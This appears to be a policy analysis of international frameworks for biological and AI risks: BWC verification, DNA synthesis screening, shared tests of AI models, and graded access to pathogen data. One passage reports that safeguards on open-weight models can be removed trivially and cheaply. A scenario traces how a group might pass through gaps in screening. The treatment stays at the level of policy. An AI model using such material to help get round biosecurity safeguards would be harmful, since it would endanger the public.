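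Keeping a model closed may not fully prevent its abilities from spreading. In June a White House adviser accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using distillation to copy abilities from Anthropic's Fable when it built its open-weight model, Kimi K3. China rejects such accusations as groundless. If this accusation is true, abilities that Anthropic kept behind its safeguards have reached a model that anyone can modify.

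Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that these risks threaten every country, so the United States and China should agree on common norms. He is even open to the two countries exchanging intelligence. The shared interest is plausible, but many of the developers who worry him work under pseudonyms and outside any formal oversight. A norm agreed between governments would not reach them directly, and monitoring, his other main proposal, might detect a dangerous model only after people had copied it.

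#### How much do these differences matter?

Different attitudes to regulation have prevented joint declarations. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI and later voted against the UN's scientific panel. These differences have had less effect on developers' practices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code, and the American state laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks. A company that sells in both the EU and the United States has good reason to prepare one set of documents for both, even if the two would never agree on a joint law.

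### What compliance costs poorer countries

SecureDNA and IBBIS offer their screening tools free, but a supplier still has to pay staff to use them. According to the Hindustan Times article on Indian biosecurity, those staff have to connect the software to the ordering system, assess the orders it flags, protect customers' secrets and keep records that an auditor can read.

This cost burdens small companies most, because any supplier that screens properly needs some of a specialist's time, however few orders it has. As an invented example, suppose a trained reviewer costs $40,000 a year. A company with 2,000 orders a year that needs one reviewer would pay $20 per order, while a company with 200,000 orders that needs five would pay $1 per order.

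There appear to be no published estimates of what laboratory oversight or AI testing would cost a government with a small budget. Britain gave the forerunner of its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, which gives an idea of what a leading testing programme can cost. A poorer country could run a much smaller programme or rely on other countries' tests, but without estimates its finance ministry can't plan for a programme and donors don't know how much to offer.

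Some governments see safety rules as a barrier to development, and cost is only one reason. A country with a young biotechnology industry would have to pay for the rules now, while most of the benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would go to the rest of the world. The rules would also widen the gap with richer countries if they delayed laboratory supplies or put small companies out of business. Importing states make a similar complaint about export controls in the dispute over Article X.

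A dispute over influenza shows how such a grievance can block cooperation. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with WHO's laboratory network. Its government had learned that a foreign company was using an Indonesian sample to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Scientists elsewhere lost access to samples they needed to track the virus. Appeals to global safety had not persuaded governments to cooperate, but payment and a promise of supplies did. Under a framework that WHO's members agreed on in 2011, companies that use the network help pay for pandemic preparations, and those that receive samples also agree to provide vaccines or other help in a pandemic.

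#### An Indian proposal for shared services

The Hindustan Times article proposes an Indian screening service that would give small suppliers and laboratories hands-on help running open-source tools. A separate body would check the results, and buyers could see immediately whether a supplier's accreditation was current. The article also proposes published time limits on reviews and a way to appeal when a supplier delays a harmless order.

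India's digital payment system needed approval from only one country's regulators. The article acknowledges that a screening certificate, by contrast, is worth little unless foreign buyers and governments accept it. It recommends that India start with its own publicly funded research, then use the 2027 BWC review conference to propose a common minimum standard, help for developing countries and mutual recognition of trusted assessments.

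This is an opinion article, not government policy, and it doesn't estimate the service's cost. The idea is still more promising than asking each small supplier to hire its own experts, because many suppliers could share reviewers.

Limited capacity helps explain why some African suppliers have never had clear rules to follow, but it explains much less about the gaps in wealthier countries. The United Kingdom can afford to enforce screening but still relies on voluntary guidance, and the United States has left privately funded buyers out of its policy.

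### Secrecy and mistrust

Governments study what an attacker might do so that they can protect their people and troops. Publishing all the results would reveal weaknesses in their defences, but if they keep the work secret, other governments may suspect a weapons programme. In September 2001, weeks after the United States rejected the BWC protocol, American journalists revealed secret projects in which government researchers had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomb and assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment. Officials said the work was defensive and lawful, but the United States had not included it in its annual reports under the treaty.

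Attempts to reassure rivals through visits have had mixed results. In 1992 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to open biological sites to one another. Experts visited several civilian sites, but the governments could not agree on access to military ones. The process broke down within a few years, and Western experts never saw inside Russia's military biological laboratories.

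#### Russia's allegations about foreign laboratories

Since the 1990s, the United States has helped former Soviet republics secure dangerous pathogens and improve their public health laboratories. The Pentagon says it has supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites in Ukraine. Russia claims that this programme hides work on biological weapons. Its formal complaints in 2022 did not produce a finding in its favour, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

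After Russian officials made similar accusations about an American-funded laboratory near Tbilisi, Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect it in November 2018. They found no evidence of non-peaceful work, but Russia continued to make the accusations. A voluntary visit can reassure governments that are willing to consider the evidence, but it can't stop a government from repeating an accusation it finds politically useful. Such accusations also make it riskier for poorer countries to accept foreign help with their laboratories, which many of them need.

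#### How AI could add to the suspicion

Nathan Paxton argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that competition over AI could change how China interprets American biological research. Prominent Americans want to keep China from sharing in AI advances, and some of them also warn that AI could end humanity. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States would use an advantage in AI against them, and begin to suspect American intentions in biology too. If China responded with more secret defensive work, American suspicion would grow, a pattern political scientists call a security dilemma.

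Paxton bases this on a general theory of how leaders perceive their rivals and gives no evidence that Chinese officials have changed their view of American biological research. He also notes that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, which gives any state a reason not to want them. The warning is still useful because the danger he describes exists even if neither country has a weapons programme.

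Governments also hesitate to share information about hazards because it can reveal their own capabilities. Suppose an American developer finds that its new model can help design a dangerous pathogen. Warning China might help officials there check Chinese models for similar abilities, but it would also reveal to a rival what the American model can do, and perhaps what to ask it. Triolo expects the new incident channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

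Governments have overcome this reluctance before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. But voluntary arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement, according to War on the Rocks.

### The main obstacle to each kind of agreement

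Mistrust is the main obstacle to a stronger BWC. Inspectors would need access to the sites that governments most want to protect, and under the consensus rule, one unwilling government can block the whole system. More money would help poorer countries submit their reports, but a lack of money for inspections was not why the United States rejected the protocol in 2001.

The biggest problem for DNA screening at present is that large economies are reluctant to make it compulsory. Even if the United States, the European Union and China all required screening and enforced it, reaching IFP's coverage target would still require more than a third of suppliers elsewhere to screen. Limited capacity would then matter much more, and shared services like the one proposed for India could determine whether the target is met.

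The main obstacle to a common AI test depends on which countries are involved. Allies mostly have to find a safe way to exchange hazardous details. Between the United States and China, rivalry matters more, because each government would learn from the results how far the other's models had advanced. Open-weight release also gives American testers easier access. They can download a leading Chinese model and examine it without permission, while Chinese testers would need an American company's cooperation to test a closed model with its safeguards switched off.

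## Which designs for a shared framework have been proposed, and would they work?

Mistrust, commercial interests and a lack of money block different agreements, so a design that avoids one of these obstacles can still run into another. Specialists have put forward at least six kinds of shared framework, from inspections under the BWC to limits on the data that developers use to train biological AI tools. Four questions help to compare them:

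- Can other countries check whether a state complies?
- Will the states that matter join?
- Can the rules change as fast as the technology?
- Do countries outside the leading group have a say?

Which countries help write the rules matters for security as well as fairness. By IFP's count, 31% of the companies that sell gene-length DNA are outside the United States, the European Union and China, and the governments there may not enforce rules they had no part in writing.

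### Binding verification, or a return to 1925

*The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), a briefing note from Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, proposes giving the convention a stronger institution, a verification regime and a capacity to review new science. It assumes that the ban will not stay relevant without all three.

This design would include most countries, because about 190 states already belong to the BWC, and the consensus rule would give small and large countries the same veto. That rule also makes binding verification very hard to adopt. Willing states could negotiate a separate treaty on verification, as they did on landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. If they also stayed out of a verification treaty, it would not cover the countries whose laboratories worry other governments most.

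Inspections would also do little about individuals and small groups, who are the main concern in most discussions of AI. Supporters can reply that a state programme could do far more damage. The ban itself would not need updating, but changing the inspection procedures by consensus could take years.

If the December talks fail, governments could turn to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. CBW Events calls it an obvious choice because its remit would cover investigations of alleged use and the scientific advice they need. The Protocol also has no equivalent of Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance scientific advice against cooperation.

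The protocol is much narrower than the BWC. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that it belongs to the laws of war and did not itself restrict acquiring or stockpiling weapons. It has 146 parties. According to CNTR's *International Treaties Related to Biological Weapons Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2024), many of them declared on signing that they would not be bound towards a state that broke the rules, in effect reserving a right to retaliate in kind. The protocol has fewer parties than the BWC, but this matters less than it might seem because lawyers generally regard the ban on use as binding on every state.

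The UN Secretary-General can already investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, and a team working under that procedure went to Syria in 2013. Strengthening the procedure would be worthwhile, but it would help only after an attack. Dropping Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention from the talks would simplify them, but it would remove the part that many poorer countries care about most.

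### A new agency

Russia suggested creating an Organisation for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons at a BWC meeting in 2014, as part of a return to talks on a binding protocol, according to The Trench's *Days of Future Past*. For AI, OpenAI's leaders proposed in May 2023 an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The proposed authority would inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could restrict how the developer used the resulting system.

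The IAEA can track uranium and plutonium because they are scarce and hard to produce. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and an agency could plausibly monitor the data centres that train the largest models. But an agency that looked for huge training runs would miss a small biological tool like Evo 2. A biological agency could register DNA suppliers and visit vaccine plants, though with less certainty than the OPCW has about chemicals.

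Hanfling and Tewell, writing for the German Marshall Fund, argue that the world "does not need more biosecurity institutions" and should make the existing ones work together. This is a good argument against duplicating WHO's outbreak networks, but coordination can't give the existing institutions powers that none of them has. The BWC's support unit has no right to conduct inspections, and the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

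A new agency could decide by majority, as the OPCW does, and so revise its rules faster than the BWC's members can revise theirs. It could also attract poorer countries by offering help with laboratories and training, just as the IAEA has helped its members use nuclear technology for medicine, farming and energy since its early years.

The difficulty is negotiating such a framework and bringing it into force. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it took another four years to take effect. Support in principle also doesn't reliably predict what a state will accept. Russia, for example, proposed the biological agency in 2014 but is now among the states objecting to the much weaker package in Geneva.

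### A common minimum among willing states

Experts at RAND's Paris workshop suggested flexible "coalitions of the willing". For DNA screening, the incentive to join would be the access to American customers that Hopkins describes. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, argues that Chinese companies would also have to comply or lose access to the world's largest market.

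This design would probably be the quickest to start and update. Each member could change its own rules, as Australia Group members do, and officials could check compliance by testing any supplier that wanted a certificate. But it would have the same gap as the American policy, because companies that sell only at home could ignore it.

Supporters can argue that a coalition of large markets would leave fewer of these companies in business, and that free software makes joining cheap. This is a reasonable argument about companies that export, but it doesn't address local suppliers whose governments have no rule to enforce.

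*The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) offers another way to reach those governments. It argues that the BWC, the CWC and Resolution 1540 already oblige states to control synthetic DNA, and that states should do so through screening. If governments accepted this reading, they could treat a common minimum as a way to carry out duties they already have. But the BWC and Resolution 1540 let each state choose its own measures, so a government could accept the duty and still reject the coalition's standard.

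The coalition's weakest point is that countries outside it would face rules they had not helped to write. Importing states already have this complaint about the Australia Group. The coalition could give supplier countries such as India a seat from the start, though this would slow decisions.

### A US–China agreement on screening

A deal between the United States and China would be smaller still. The idea predates the current AI dialogue. In 2024 The Diplomat argued for cooperation between Washington and Beijing, and reported that many non-proliferation experts wanted rules to focus on the point where a digital design becomes physical. In February 2026 NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, neither of which speaks for its government, issued a joint statement calling for mandatory screening of orders and customers (NTI, 2026). The version on NTI's website adds that the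 requirements should fit each country's own laws and practices.

ChinaTalk makes the fullest case for DNA screening. Screening concerns only one step in a long supply chain and is relatively easy to check. It also costs AI developers almost nothing, since DNA companies do the work, so neither government would have to slow its own AI industry. Each country could start alone and show the other what it had done, which ChinaTalk calls "demonstrated" cooperation.

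#### Could each side check the other?

Each government could make some checks without the other's permission. It could read the other's law, and American officials could order harmless test sequences that a working screening system ought to flag. If Chinese suppliers missed 10% of such orders, 30 independent tests would reveal at least one failure about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If they missed only 1%, that chance would fall to 26%, and officials would need about 300 tests to raise it to 95%. That is still practical, because IFP's figures imply roughly 66 suppliers of gene-length DNA in China, so five orders from each would make 330. Five orders would also quickly expose a company that never screened.

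The method works less well for domestic sales. A supplier might check foreign customers carefully but approve local ones with little scrutiny. To test this, American officials would need buyers inside China, whom Beijing could treat as spies, and Chinese testers would face the same problem in the United States. The two governments could instead agree on a set of test orders, which each would place with suppliers in its own country while a few observers from the other side watched. Neither could confirm that the other's military laboratories weren't secretly exempt from screening, though screening is not meant to constrain governments.

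Existing distrust would limit how the two sides used the results. Sobolik's *Pathogen Policy* quotes the US Commerce Department's view that subsidiaries of the Chinese company BGI pose "a significant risk of diversion to China's military programs". An agency that believes this is unlikely to send BGI the names of suspicious customers. It could still use test orders to learn whether BGI screens them, because that requires no trust in the company's intentions.

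ChinaTalk's argument also has an internal tension. If each country benefits from screening regardless of what the other does, neither needs an agreement. ChinaTalk supports an agreement because buyers could avoid an American rule by ordering from China. But in that case American safety depends on Chinese compliance, and the quality of the checks matters more than the idea of demonstrated cooperation suggests.

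#### How much would two countries cover?

By IFP's count, the United States and China have 58% of gene-length suppliers, and IFP's modelling suggests that screening by these suppliers alone would fall well short of a serious barrier. If no supplier elsewhere screened and nobody shared refusals, at least one of the five orders in the earlier calculation would get through about 96% of the time. The two countries' combined share of sales is similar. Zhang (2025), in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, puts China's market at 0.9 billion yuan out of 7.16 billion worldwide in the 2023 financial year, about an eighth. Adding the American share of 30–40% gives roughly half, although the two estimates may define the market differently.

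Screening is cheap for AI developers but may not be for DNA companies. An older report, the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, warned that as synthesis became cheaper, screening would make up a growing share of its price. ChinaTalk expects AI to make customer checks cheaper too, which could offset this.

Other countries would have no say in a deal between the United States and China. The deal might still help them if the two governments published the standard and invited others to use it, because a country could then adopt it without appearing to take either side.

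### Common thresholds and shared tests for AI models

The Paris workshop's "if-then" rules would apply before anyone orders DNA. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes linking thresholds agreed in advance to responses such as access for vetted users only, closer monitoring, or limits on releasing a model's weights. This assumes that evaluators can measure a dangerous ability before a model is public.

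Limits on release matter most for open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says her team found that several such models were about as capable as the leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. If a model crossed a threshold after publication, therefore, nobody could carry out the required response.

Deciding which biological tools to test is difficult. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article in *Science*, suggested starting with models trained on biological data using more than 10²⁶ operations, and with smaller models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. Evo 2 would have met neither criterion, because it needed far less computing power and its developers excluded the most worrying viruses from its training data.

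Virologists also doubt that a computer test could show that a model had designed a new pathogen. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, analysed mid-2024 interviews with 20 specialists from American institutions. Most said that only laboratory experiments could show this, and none suggested that computer results would be enough. An evaluator should not make a pathogen to find out. The bacteriophage study suggests a partial answer, because researchers can test a design method on viruses that are harmless to people. Whether success with those viruses predicts success with human viruses is unknown.

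It is also unclear how much warning a threshold would give. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, that nobody can say whether early signs of an ability to design viruses would lead to a full ability within six months or a year. A sensible agreement would trigger its first response at a capability well below the level that worries people.

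Many of the virologists thought a single policy for all countries was out of reach, but that countries could more easily agree on what a policy should cover. Shared tests would be one way to do this. Evaluators could update them quickly, and allies could compare results even if each kept its own threshold. But the two countries that matter most also have the strongest reasons to hide their results from each other. Countries without a testing institute would have to accept others' findings unless the agreement paid for their scientists to take part.

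### Graded access to hazardous data

The newest proposal covers the data used to train biological AI tools. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into a framework of five Biosecurity Data Levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself, but the abstract of the *Science* version, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), says only that the proposal expands on their call.

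| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Main control on access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General features of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | How animal viruses spread to new hosts or avoid detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses more dangerous | Approval of each use |
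| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Screening of users in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they would send their code to the data and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY already handles English health records this way. A model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover only new data but apply to privately funded scientists too. Researchers would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

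The case for controlling data is that it takes expensive laboratory work to produce, while computing power and code are now easy to find. The developers of Evo 2 and of ESM3, a protein model, both found that models trained without virus data do worse on virus tasks. Guarding the data could also make open models safer to publish, since users would lack the data needed to restore a missing ability. In a memo for EBRC, Judd (2026) similarly argues that US government data collections can be opened safely only with managed access, because combining records that are harmless separately can reveal something hazardous.

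#### What scientists who rely on open data say

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, tests it against January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks other scientists were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine developers were using the results before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have fallen under the proposal's level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but a panel would have had to recognise the outbreak as serious before anybody knew how far it would spread.

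Governments could reduce the delay by lifting restrictions automatically when a new human disease appears, and letting the panel decide when to restore them. This would release hazardous data when public attention is high, but keeping the restrictions in place could slow a vaccine.

Other critics question the scope of the restrictions. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites WHO's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and controlling epidemics. It also cites experts who doubt that withholding pathogen data would have much effect, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models can predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do, and say the levels would need revision if that approach generalised. They describe the restricted data as a narrow subset. That description fits the upper levels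 better than level 1, which as written could include any new genome of a virus that infects an animal or plant.

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* reports that in 2025 the US National Academies favored monitoring for worrying datasets while building more of them for research. The academies' report found that no AI tool could design a completely new virus. The bacteriophage results, released as a preprint that September, weaken the case for relying on monitoring alone.

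The proposal has mixed prospects on the four questions. Databases could show each other their access records, but the main public collections currently allow anonymous downloads, as Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* points out. The board could revise the levels regularly. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because one open database would be enough to undo it.

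Poorer countries have particular reason to be wary. *Equity in pathogen genomic surveillance* notes that many outbreaks begin in lower-income countries, whose scientists collect the samples, while richer institutions turn the sequences into patented products. If those scientists had to apply abroad to use data from their own patients, some governments might stop sharing, as Indonesia did with bird flu samples. According to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), the *Science* proposal says that biosecurity rules should not exclude researchers from less wealthy countries. Including them would require paying for their access, since secure computing on the scale AI needs is expensive.

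### One tool, three countries

Suppose a university laboratory in country A publishes an open-weight biological AI tool. A small group in country B downloads it, trains it further and produces a harmful design, then orders the DNA from a company in country C. Publishing, downloading and further training such a tool are ordinary science when the purpose is peaceful. Scientific American reports that other researchers have already adapted the model used to design the bacteriophages for new tasks.

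| Design | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| BWC verification | A government programme in B, if inspectors had reason to visit | The release, the small group and the order |
| Geneva Protocol | Evidence of who was responsible, after an attack | Everything before the attack |
| New agency | The order, if the agency supervised suppliers in C | The tool, if only large training runs had to be declared |
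| Common minimum with market access | The order, if C belonged or the supplier wanted customers in member countries | An order from a supplier that sold only elsewhere |
| US–China agreement | The order, if C was the United States or China | An order from any other country |
| Common thresholds and tests | The release, if someone tested the tool first and A could stop it | A tool nobody tested, or an ability that B's users added later |
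| Graded access to data | The further training in B, if it needed new restricted data | Training on data that is already public |

Testing before release is less likely than it sounds. A speaker at a National Academies workshop said that many people who build these tools don't care about publication and post them online, where no journal or funder reviews them first. Most of the proposed frameworks that could stop the group in time have their last chance when it places its order with C, and the screening software would still have to recognise an unfamiliar design.

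No single organisation would see the whole sequence. The laboratory in A would not know who had downloaded its tool, and the company in C would see only an order. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report from August 2026, which argues that signals like these look ambiguous separately but can form a clear pattern together. Collecting them would require a shared system that no company or agency can provide alone. The developer of an open-weight tool has no record of what users ask it, so the useful signals here would come from the database that supplied the training data and from the DNA company.

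Two imperfect barriers could be worth having. In an invented example, if data controls stopped half of such groups and screening caught 72% of the orders from the rest, 14% would succeed (0.50 × 0.28). This assumes that the barriers fail independently. In practice, a group skilled enough to get round the data controls would also be better than average at getting round screening, so the true figure would be higher.

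### Which proposals fit together

According to the RAND report, controls on materials and information might stop attackers with few resources, but states and other well-resourced groups have to be deterred. Under that division, BWC verification and a biological agency would deal mainly with governments, and screening, model tests and data controls mainly with everyone else. All of these measures could operate side by side, and a binding BWC protocol would probably need an agency to carry it out.

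Data levels and model thresholds support each other particularly well. Evaluators could use data levels, rather than computing power, to decide which small tools to test, and good data controls would let governments allow more open releases. A US–China screening agreement could also become the core of a wider common minimum standard if both countries used the same test orders and others could join.

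Other combinations would be difficult. The United States can't use its market to reward Chinese suppliers for screening while the BIOSECURE Act shuts some of them out for other reasons. A coalition that restricted trade with non-members would strengthen the complaints about Article X and make agreement at the BWC harder. Limits on releasing weights conflict with the policies of both Washington and Beijing, which favour open-weight models. States could legally strengthen the Geneva Protocol and the BWC together, but few governments have enough diplomats or money for both, so a move to the protocol would probably end serious work on verifying compliance with the BWC.
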